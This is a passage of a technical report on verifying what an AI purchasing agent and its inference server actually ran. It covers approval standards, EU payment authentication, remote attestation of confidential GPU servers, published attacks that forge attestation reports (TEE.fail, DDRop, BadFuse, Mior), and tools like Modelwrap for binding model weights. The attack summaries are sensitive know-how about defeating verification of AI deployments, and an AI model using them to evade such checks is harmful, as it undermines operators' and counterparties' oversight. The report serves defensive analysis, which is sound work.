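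CIBA doesn't fit agents very well because the agent has to start the process, and the need for approval may become clear only after the task has begun. According to IDPro, Jeff Lombardo, who co-wrote the AIMS draft, lists this as a gap in the standards. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill it by letting the service request the approval. On receiving the $38,000 order, the supplier would return a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to an authorization server, which would obtain the approval. The agent would then return to the supplier with a token for that one transaction.

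| Method | Who decides that approval is needed | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Click in the agent's window | Whoever built or configured the agent | Nothing it can check |
| AIMS with CIBA | The authorization server | An access token from that server |
| Transaction challenge | The supplier | An access token for one transaction |
| Agent Authenticator | The manager, in the mandate; the supplier can add its own rules | The manager's passkey signature over the order |

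With the two token methods, the supplier trusts the authorization server to have asked a real person. That is reasonable if the supplier runs the server. If the manufacturer runs it, the supplier is relying on a party it might later have a dispute with, and the manager's own signature would be better evidence.

### Paying for the order

The supplier sends an invoice, so the order and the payment are separate events. Laws on payment authentication apply to the payment.

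In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that the payer initiates. The payer must use at least two independent factors of different types, and for online payments the authentication must also be specific to the amount and the recipient. A code for a $38,000 payment to the supplier therefore can't authorise a payment of $380,000 or a transfer to somebody else. Ganesan's signed AgentData would do something similar for the order.

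If the manufacturer were in the EU and paid the invoice by bank transfer, an employee in its accounts department might have to authenticate, which would give the company a second chance to question the bearings. But the rules let banks skip this check for companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if regulators are satisfied that these are at least as secure. A large manufacturer could therefore order and pay without anybody touching a security key.

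An agent that pays by card as it orders is harder to fit under PSD2, which dates from 2015 and has no category for AI agents. PSD2 does allow subscriptions in which the customer authenticates once and the merchant initiates the later charges. An agent's mandate is similar, but the customer's own software starts each purchase, so it isn't clear that the same treatment applies.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a successor, the Payment Services Regulation, would let both factors be the same type as long as they are independent. Two hardware keys could then be enough. Software can operate those more easily than a fingerprint sensor, but that doesn't settle whether it may use them on the payer's behalf.

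The card companies are working on agents' purchases largely through the FIDO Alliance, which announced two strands of work in April. A new group on agent authentication, whose first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is looking at how people delegate tasks to agents. The Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists among its aims letting agents sign in without holding their users' raw credentials. The existing payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases that agents initiate.

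The payments group started from two contributions, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how a customer defines consent and passes authority to an agent. Verifiable Intent standardises how to record that consent as evidence. In the bearings example, AP2 could express the $5,000 limit, and Verifiable Intent could help the supplier show that the manager had agreed to it.

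Kaushik expects that people may consent in advance and the agent may buy later, through an interface nobody sees. The main question in a dispute is then whether the purchase stayed within the agreed limits. That is easy to answer for a $38,000 order under a $5,000 limit. It is harder to say who should pay for $4,750 of bearings that the agent was allowed to buy but the factory didn't need. In August, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* still listed liability and authority among the complex questions that such purchases depend on.

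## Attesting the machine that serves the model

The purchasing agent sent the order at 2:14, but the model that chose the bearings ran on a different machine. In Case A, that machine is an inference server inside a confidential virtual machine, which the manufacturer rents from a cloud company. The agent's signature on the order provides no evidence of what was running on that server.

Remote attestation can provide such evidence. Hardware in the inference server measures the software as it starts and signs the measurement. A remote party then checks the signed measurement before relying on the server.

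### The roles in an attestation

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) provides the usual vocabulary for attestation. It describes an architecture rather than a protocol, and it separates several jobs that are easy to confuse.

| Role | Job | In Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The rented inference server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The maker of the processor |
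| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that an approved system should have | Whoever builds the server's software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and endorsements, then issues a result | A service that the supplier trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The supplier |

One company may do several of these jobs. If the pump manufacturer ran the verifier, for example, the supplier would have little evidence beyond the manufacturer's word.

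The result can reach the supplier by two routes. In the passport model, the inference server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and presents it with each order. In the background-check model, the server gives the raw evidence to the supplier, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model is simpler for the supplier, which doesn't have to contact the verifier for each order, but the result could be hours old by 2:14. The background-check model can use fresh evidence for each order, but the supplier may see details of the machine that the manufacturer would prefer to keep private.

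### How a confidential virtual machine starts

The hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines on a cloud server, can normally read and change their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and stops the hypervisor from altering it. A protected area like this is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

Suppose the inference server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. A typical start goes like this:

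1. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's firmware into memory. It adds hashes of the kernel (the core of the operating system) and of the kernel's command line, a line of text with startup settings.
2. A small security processor inside the AMD chip hashes this initial memory. The result is the launch measurement.
3. The firmware loads the kernel and command line, and stops if they don't match the hashes from step 1.
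4. Once the system is running, its software creates a key pair and asks the security processor for a report. It can include 64 bytes of its own choice.
5. The security processor signs the report and returns it.

The kernel command line often contains a hash of the disk image. If the kernel checks the disk against that hash, the launch measurement indirectly covers the inference software too. Changing the command line to switch off the check also changes the measurement.

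A simplified report might contain:

```
measurement        the hash from step 2
firmware version   version numbers for the chip's own software
policy             debugging not allowed
chip id            an identifier for this processor
report data        64 bytes supplied by the virtual machine
signature          by a key that belongs to this chip
```

The virtual machine would normally fill the report data with

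*d* = H(*n* ‖ *pk*),

where *n* is the verifier's nonce and *pk* is the public key from step 4. This ties the key to the measured machine, so the inference server can later use the key to sign or to open an encrypted connection.

The verifier then checks several things:

- **Signature.** A chain of certificates leads from the chip's key to AMD's root key.
- **Version.** The chip's firmware is recent enough to include the fixes that the verifier requires.
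- **Nonce.** The report data matches the nonce that the verifier sent.
- **Measurement.** The launch measurement equals a reference value.
- **Policy.** Debugging is off, since the hypervisor could otherwise read the memory.

The version check is only useful if old firmware can't pretend to be new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that AMD's earlier design gave each chip one fixed signing key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key, and sign reports that claimed any version. SEV-SNP gives each version its own key instead. The chip starts from a secret root seed, *s*₂₅₅, and calculates a chain of further seeds:

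*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ).

In simplified form, version 9 of the firmware receives *s*₉. It can calculate *s*₈ by hashing, but it can't reverse the hash to find *s*₁₀. An attacker who breaks into version 9 therefore can't sign as version 10, though one who gets the root seed can sign as any version.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the launch measurement may be weeks old. Like a TPM's startup registers, the measurement wouldn't reveal a later break-in. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, states another limit: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

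### AMD, Intel and Amazon

Intel's equivalent technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Amazon's cloud has Nitro Enclaves, small isolated virtual machines that run beside a customer's ordinary one.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hardware measures | Initial memory, which usually includes the firmware and hashes of the kernel and command line | Initial memory, plus later startup stages in registers that software can only extend | The enclave image, with separate hashes for parts such as the kernel and the application |
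| What signs the report | A security processor in the chip | An enclave that Intel has approved | Amazon's Nitro system |
| Whose root key the verifier relies on | AMD's | Intel's | Amazon's |
| Main party to trust | AMD | Intel | Amazon |

With Nitro, the cloud company is also the endorser. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that Amazon designed the Nitro system to prevent access by its own staff, includes this promise in its service terms, and had an outside company review it. That may satisfy a supplier who worries mainly about the pump manufacturer, but it gives less assurance to someone who suspects Amazon.

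AMD and Intel reduce the need to trust the cloud company but don't remove it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the design assumes that the hypervisor's operator may be hostile and that the hardware's owner won't physically attack it. In current clouds, the operator and the owner are usually the same company.

### Adding the GPU

Large language models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. The main processor's report doesn't cover them, so a server could produce a valid report and still send every prompt to an unprotected GPU.

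Recent NVIDIA GPUs can produce reports of their own. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes ways to attest properties of large models, an H100 GPU measures its startup code, its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. The confidential virtual machine must obtain and check this evidence before it trusts the GPU the host has attached. The virtual machine and the GPU then encrypt the data they exchange, because the host controls the connection between them.

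Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider accelerators without such features. The host can reserve one for the protected virtual machine, but they warn that this approach "is not airtight", partly because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

The verifier needs to know that both reports came from the same server. Otherwise, an operator can pass off a GPU attestation from a different computer as its own, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did in *TEE.fail* while running a language model service with no TEE protection.

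Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and passes it to the verifier. The confidential virtual machine can do this job by adding a hash of the GPU's report *G* to its own report data:

*d* = H(*n* ‖ *pk* ‖ H(*G*)).

The hash shows only that the virtual machine had a copy of *G*. The software inside must also have checked that the GPU at the other end of its encrypted link is the one that signed *G*. The verifier can rely on that check if the launch measurement matches software that performs it. Chuang and colleagues bypassed this check by forging the Intel report, so no trustworthy software was verifying the GPU.

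*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, notes that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. An intruder who later takes over the virtual machine could therefore weaken the GPU's protection as well.

### The cost in speed

Recent measurements suggest that protection slows a model down only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) ran language models on H100 GPUs with and without protection. Protection reduced throughput (the text produced per second) by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as inputs and batches (groups of requests handled together) got larger.

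Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the newer B200 with Intel TDX. They compared protected and unprotected runs on one physical server and found a performance loss of about 1–3% with a good configuration. With standard inference software the loss was 30–40%, which they attribute to settings an operator can change. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so the higher figure may be closer to what a customer sees at first.

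Part of the slowdown comes from a fixed delay each time the main processor gives the GPU work, which explains why large batches help. If protection adds half a millisecond to a step that takes 10 milliseconds, the slowdown is 5%, but it falls to 1.25% if a larger batch makes the step last 40 milliseconds. The rest grows with the traffic between GPUs, because the B200 encrypts that too, so a model that needs eight GPUs may slow down more than one that fits on a single GPU.

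Switching models also takes longer on protected servers than on unprotected ones, according to earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The delay would hardly affect the purchasing agent, which uses the same model all night.

### The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic wrote a design for confidential inference in June 2025. The design sets out principles and doesn't describe how Anthropic serves Claude. It assumes that the model's owner, the user and the cloud company don't trust each other. The owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the user wants the same for the prompts.

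The design has three components:

- **The inference service** runs inside a TEE. It receives encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them there, runs the model and returns the output. Programs outside the TEE only carry encrypted data in and out.
- **The provisioning procedure** encrypts the weights before they reach the cloud. A key service releases the decryption key only to a TEE with an approved attestation.
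- **The build environment** turns source code into the software image that the TEE will run.

The build environment largely determines what an outsider can check, though it gets less attention than the hardware. A launch measurement is useful only if someone can connect it to software they have inspected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code. They also want evidence that the finished image came from that code, because whoever builds the image could add a back door.

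The most convincing method is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The supplier, or an auditor it trusts, could build the image, calculate the expected launch measurement, and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Without a reproducible build, an auditor can use software tools to compare the finished program with the source, or the parties can rely on an outside organisation that has already done so.

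An old image with a known flaw still produces valid reports, so an attacker might run it on purpose. To prevent this, the verifier has to delete the reference values of retired images.

The design has two gaps for the supplier. First, its main goal is secrecy, and it treats the user's ability to verify the software as optional. The supplier needs that verification but doesn't need the prompt kept secret. Second, the program in the TEE is a general loader that can run many models, which is a sensible engineering choice but means that its launch measurement can stay the same when the operator changes the weights.

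If the developer in Case B adopted the design, its API could return an attestation report with each reply. The manufacturer could pass the report to the supplier, and the developer's weights would stay private.

### What outsiders can check in deployed services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Under the original design, Apple publishes the software images for its servers and lists their measurements in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. Researchers can inspect the images and run them in a test environment.

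Outsiders can therefore check which software Apple has approved, and Apple would struggle to hide a version made for one customer, but they can't examine the chips in Apple's servers. Apple makes the hardware, writes the software and issues the root key, so the evidence depends on trusting Apple, much as Nitro's depends on trusting Amazon.

Meta's Private Processing uses TEEs for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists it among the systems affected by relay attacks, in which a user checks one server but is connected to another. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that TEEs do not resolve the conflict between AI features and secure messaging.

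### Attacks through the memory slots

A processor can protect data inside the chip more easily than data in the server's memory modules. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its motherboard slot. Researchers published three interposer attacks in 2025 and a fourth in September 2026.

| Attack | Target | Cost of the equipment | What an attacker gains |
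|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, an older technology that protects single programs, on servers with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | Secrets from protected memory, including signing keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | About $50 | The ability to extract secrets and to corrupt or replay protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, which can sign false reports |
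| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, a genuine signature on a false launch measurement |

The interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Chuang and colleagues, who built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, report that earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for such equipment. The attacker also needs control of the server's software. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

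TEE.fail works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a fully updated machine. Anyone with that key can sign a report for any software on any computer.

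*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory, but it has no way to check whether the data is current. The researchers built a board that makes the memory silently ignore chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, they used this to overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The processor then signed a valid report that contained the measurement of a trusted system. Intel's optional mode with stronger integrity checks doesn't prevent this forgery.

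The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data. This is especially relevant to a disputed order because the pump manufacturer, if it owned the inference server, could run any model and present a report for the approved software.

### What the chip makers say

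The makers generally don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA's GPU threat model builds on those of Intel TDX and AMD SEV, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, so it starts from the same exclusion of physical attacks.

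AMD has at least once released firmware updates, as an extra precaution, for an attack it considered outside its threat model. That attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), also needs physical access.

Updates can't easily stop the memory attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that new microcode (the processor's internal software) can't change how current processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted repeated data differently each time. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted server processors to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic for now.

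The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security but worries about its software. It poorly suits services that accept any server with a valid report. Chuang and colleagues found such services in blockchain networks, where a stranger can join with a machine at home.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a recommendation from RAND, a research organisation, that TEEs protecting the weights of dangerous models should include defences against physical attack. Intel doesn't promise such defences for TDX, nor does AMD for SEV-SNP.

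### Proof of a known data centre

The usual reply is that installing an interposer requires physical access to the server. If the verifier accepts reports only from machines in well-guarded data centres, a hobbyist can't use the attack by tampering with their own server.

A verifier can enforce this in several ways:

- It can keep a list of individual processors that someone has confirmed are in secure buildings. Birkholz and colleagues describe this narrowing of trust, and note that an organisation with many machines may prefer to run its own endorser.
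- An organisation can vouch for the machines it controls, in addition to the chip maker's endorsement. *TEE Anchor* proposes a scheme of this kind that works across different TEEs.
- The virtual machine's report can be linked to evidence about the cloud company's hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes doing this with a TPM on the same physical server.

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to adopt location checks or lists of approved processors, according to Chuang and colleagues.

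In Case A, this would help the supplier considerably. The manufacturer has the strongest motive to lie about the order, and it rents its server from a cloud company whose building it can't enter. It could buy a similar server, steal the attestation key and forge a report, but that server's processor wouldn't be on the list. If the cloud company sells old servers, however, someone has to take their processors off the list before a buyer can attack them.

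Knowing a server's location provides less assurance about the cloud company itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that data centre staff and contractors can reach the servers, that someone could plant an interposer before delivery, and that law enforcement could compel access. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack from software.

#### Attacks that need no visit

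Some recent attacks on AMD processors need no physical access, so a guarded building doesn't stop them.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Result | Does a known location help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadFuse (May 2026) | The host's software and the storage for its firmware | Forged reports for any firmware version | No |
| Mior (September 2026) | The hypervisor | Access to protected memory and forged reports | No |
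| SKYFALL (2026) | Privileged software on the host | Secrets leaked from protected virtual machines | No |

BadFuse affects EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin used an old firmware flaw to run their own code on the security processor and extract the root seed. With that seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including those that fix the flaw.

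In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD responds that firmware from 2021 onwards blocks the first step. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. But an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware, because the chip's permanent startup code doesn't prevent it. After extracting the seed, the attacker can sign reports that show the latest version. AMD's update therefore protects an honest host, but it doesn't help a remote verifier recognise a forged report.

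A list of approved processors fails here as well, because the forged report contains the identity of a real chip, which may be in a guarded data centre. A cautious supplier could refuse all reports from Milan processors, or accept them only where it trusts the cloud company to control the firmware.

*Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is meant to guard against, can interfere with the security processor while it sets up SEV-SNP. The setup appears to succeed, but important protections are missing. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

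*SKYFALL* describes a leak through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. If the leaked data included the key that the inference server had tied to its report, an attacker could use that key elsewhere, although the leak would not directly let them forge a report.

A customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine doesn't control the hypervisor, so the pump manufacturer couldn't normally use these attacks. It might have a better chance if it rented an entire physical server and installed its own hypervisor. The server would pass the location check because it is in a known data centre, but the manufacturer, which has a motive to lie, would control the software beneath the protected machine. The supplier therefore needs to know who runs the hypervisor as well as where the server is.

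### If the signatures themselves are weak

Attestation also depends on the mathematics of digital signatures. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

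AMD's reports use ECDSA P-384 signatures, which are not among those newer standards. It is unclear from the announcement whether that algorithm is affected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already listed this type of risk in 2025, including advances that would let an attacker forge attestation signatures.

An attacker who could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key would not need an interposer or control of the server. AMD distributes the public key in a certificate so that verifiers can check reports. The attacker could choose a processor on the approved list, calculate its private key and sign a report in its name.

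Replacing the signature algorithm would be harder on a processor than on a website, where an administrator can install a new key and certificate in minutes. A processor's root secret and first startup code are fixed during manufacture. AMD might be able to supply firmware that creates a different type of signing key from the same root secret, because the secret is a number that doesn't depend on ECDSA. But the permanent startup code checks a signature before the chip accepts new firmware. If that signature used the weak algorithm, an attacker could supply false firmware too, and the secure remedy would probably be a new processor.

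A break could also affect old disputes. Suppose the supplier has saved an attestation report from 2:13, and researchers publish a way to forge ECDSA signatures before the dispute is settled. The manufacturer could then argue that the supplier forged the report afterwards. The supplier would have a stronger case if an independent service had timestamped the report that night with one of the newer signature algorithms.

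## Tying the machine to one set of weights

An attestation report describes a machine's state at launch, but the inference server loads the model's weights from disk later. In Case A, the pump manufacturer could therefore obtain a valid report for the approved software and then load a smaller, cheaper model.

Including the weights in the launch measurement isn't very practical, because they are large and operators like to use one software image for many models. The measurement can instead include the hash of the weights that the machine should load and a program that blocks any others. It then covers the weights before the machine has opened their files.

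### How Modelwrap works

Tinfoil built an open-source tool called Modelwrap for this purpose. Suppose the manufacturer uses it for an open model with 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each.

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing open weights, and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image, always in the same layout, so anyone who repeats this step gets an identical image.
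3. It divides the image into small blocks and computes a hash tree over them. At the top of the tree is a single 32-byte root hash.
4. The manufacturer puts the root hash in a configuration file, and the hash of that file on the kernel command line.
5. At launch, the processor's measurement covers the command line. The startup software then checks the configuration file against its hash.
6. When the inference server reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, the server gets a read error instead of the data.

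The inference software needs no changes because dm-verity works underneath it. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files since 2013.

The configuration file in step 4 comes from the current design, as Tinfoil documents it. The company's original post puts the root hash directly on the command line. The file adds a link to the chain, but it also fixes which inference software runs. A simplified version might contain:

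```
model
  repo      example/planner-v2@419b…     one exact version on Hugging Face
  mpk       0900ca6b…                    begins with the root hash
container
  image     inference-server@sha256:77d1…
  command   --model /tinfoil/mpk/mpk-0900ca6b…
            --served-model-name planner-v2
```

The file is public. Anyone can rebuild the image from the listed version and compare the root hashes, as Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains. Tinfoil's release process also calculates the launch measurement that the file should produce and publishes it in a log that nobody can rewrite. The supplier can use this measurement as its reference value.

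### A hash tree for 140 GB

If the whole image had a single hash, the kernel would have to read all 140 GB before it could verify any of it. Even then, the host, which supplies the disk, could change the contents before the kernel read them again. A hash tree lets the kernel check each block as it reads it.

According to Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the tool uses 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, so one block can hold 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes. The program that builds the tree hashes every data block, packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats the process until all the hashes fit into one block.

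| Level | Hashes to store | Blocks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | – | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the last block together with a salt, an extra value that goes into every hash in the tree. The four levels take up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB. Since each level is about 1/128 the size of the one below, the overhead for any large model is close to

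1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%.

The kernel needs at most five hashes to check one data block, one for the block and one for each level of the tree. Changing a single parameter changes the hash of its block and every hash on the path to the root.

The Linux kernel documentation page *dm-verity* describes options that weaken the check. One logs a bad block but still passes on the data. Another checks each data block only the first time the kernel reads it, so it misses later changes to the disk. An auditor inspecting the measured software needs to look for these options as well as for the right root hash.

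### Tinfoil's benchmarks

The only speed figures for Modelwrap come from Tinfoil, which sells the service. It timed the building of three images:

| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The rate for the two larger models is roughly 0.7 GB per second. At that rate, the manufacturer should need a little over three minutes to build its 140 GB image, which it has to do only once per version.

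With verification, loading the model from a fast drive took about 80% longer when none of the files were already in memory. Tinfoil expects to recover some of that time with Linux 6.19, which speeds up such reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model runs at full speed because dm-verity is no longer involved. The delay would probably hardly affect the purchasing agent, since its server loads the model once and then runs for weeks.

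### Other ways to fix the weights

An operator has several alternatives to Modelwrap, and they provide evidence about different moments.

| Method | What it shows | When |
|---|---|---|
| Modelwrap | The data that the server reads from the image matches the root hash | At each read from disk |
| Weights inside the machine image | The same, for an image with one model built in | At launch, and at each read if the kernel also checks the disk |
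| Signed model files | A named publisher approved these files | When someone verifies the signature |
| Hash computed by the server | Measured software read files with this hash | While loading |
| Encrypted weights | An approved machine received the key to these weights | When the key service releases the key |

Building the weights into the machine image gives the same assurance as Modelwrap. But every model then needs its own complete image, even though most of the contents are the same. Tinfoil prefers to keep one image and attach different models to it.

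#### Signed model files

Model signing is the most widely available of these methods. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. The model's publisher lists the hash of every file, including the weights and tokenizer, and signs the list. It can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates linked to an identity such as an email address. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users of a Granite model to check that the signer was Granite.Preview@ibm.com. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

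Verifying a signature detects only changes made between signing and verification. CoSAI recommends verifying immediately before loading as well as after download, because the files may sit on a disk for months in between. A malicious hypervisor could still alter the disk after the second check, which is why Tinfoil considers signatures insufficient. Even if no one tampers with the files, a correctly signed copy of planner-v2 from the manufacturer gives the supplier no evidence that the server ever loaded it.

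Signing has one advantage over a root hash: it connects the files to a publisher's name. The manufacturer could verify the developer's signature and then build the Modelwrap image from the same files.

#### A hash computed by the server

The inference server can also hash the weights itself. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an attested server that hashes the weights and any adapter once at startup and includes that hash in the evidence for every later inference. The supplier can rely on the hash if the launch measurement covers the code that computes it. Unlike the manufacturer's configuration file, the hash reflects what the server read.

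Li, Ma and Yan (2026) point out in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* that if a program checks a file and then reopens it to load it, somebody can replace the file in between. Their loader avoids this by hashing the data in memory and passing those same bytes to the inference engine without returning to the disk. Their system runs entirely on the CPU, so an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 15 seconds per answer in one test, compared with 0.4 seconds on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

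#### Encrypted weights

The design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic releases the key to encrypted weights only to an approved machine. The exchange works like this:

1. The protected program on the inference server creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation.
2. It sends the attestation to a key service.
3. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key to the temporary public key and sends it back.
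4. The program recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

Someone who copies another machine's attestation gains nothing, because they can't decrypt the reply. But the arrangement is only as strong as the key service. If the developer uses the cloud company's service, an intruder with the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and obtain the weights directly. The developer can run its own key service or put one inside the protected machine, but both take more engineering.

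Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE published in September 2026, defines the conditions for releasing the key. The developer and the operator of the key service sign a list of approved measurements for one set of weights. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* adds that the server must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key. Someone also has to check that the approved software has no function for exporting the weights.

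All 91 checks in the standard's public tests use only synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

Before one of Li and colleagues' tests, an automatic update changed three entries in the server's boot menu. The hardware was fully up to date, but the measurements no longer matched, so the verifier withheld the key. If an operator lets its servers update themselves, the same mismatch could stop all of them from loading the model.

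A released key gives the supplier indirect evidence. The key service's log may show that an approved machine received the key to planner-v2 at midnight. But the approved program is often a general loader, which could have another model in memory, so the log doesn't show which one the server used at 2:14. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes that the user attest the machine too, before sending any data. That would let the manufacturer check the model and software for itself in Case B.

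### What a root hash leaves open

The sample configuration file shows the first gap. The root hash fixes the contents of the disk image, but the "command" line determines which files the server loads and under what name it offers them. The manufacturer could attach the correct image and have the server load a different model from inside its container, or enter any name after "served-model-name". Because the launch measurement covers these settings, an auditor who reads the whole file and inspects the container would notice, but a supplier that only compares root hashes would not.

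#### Adapters

An operator may keep an adapter in a separate file outside the image. In the common LoRA method, each modified layer computes

*f*(*h*) = *W*·*h* + λ·*B*·(*A*·*h*),

where *h* is the layer's input, *W* is the base weights, *A* and *B* are the adapter's two small matrices, and λ is a scale factor. A root hash for *W* doesn't cover the second term, which can change the model's behaviour considerably. In a reference run by Li and colleagues on hotel and restaurant dialogues, an adapted 8-billion-parameter model got 65.75% of its answers exactly right, apparently 48.75 percentage points more than without the adapter.

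The measured configuration has to include the adapter's scale factor, λ, as well as a hash of its file. Li and colleagues normally use λ = 2. When they set it to 0 on two test prompts, the outputs matched the base model's token for token, even though the adapter was present and intact.

#### Changes after loading

dm-verity checks data on its way from the disk. It has no role once the weights are in the GPU's memory, so it wouldn't detect a program that altered them there, or one that rounded the parameters to lower precision while loading. The main protection at that stage is the measured software, which should contain no function for changing the weights.

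*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way to keep checking a running model. A timer in a protected part of the device regularly triggers checks on a few selected layers, since checking all of them would be slow. As a simplified example, suppose a model has 32 layers, each check covers four at random, and an intruder has changed one. A single check misses the change with probability 28/32 = 0.875, and 20 checks all miss it with probability 0.875²⁰, or about 7%. The design is for models that run on a user's device, so it would need adapting for a data centre.

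#### Forwarding and multiple machines

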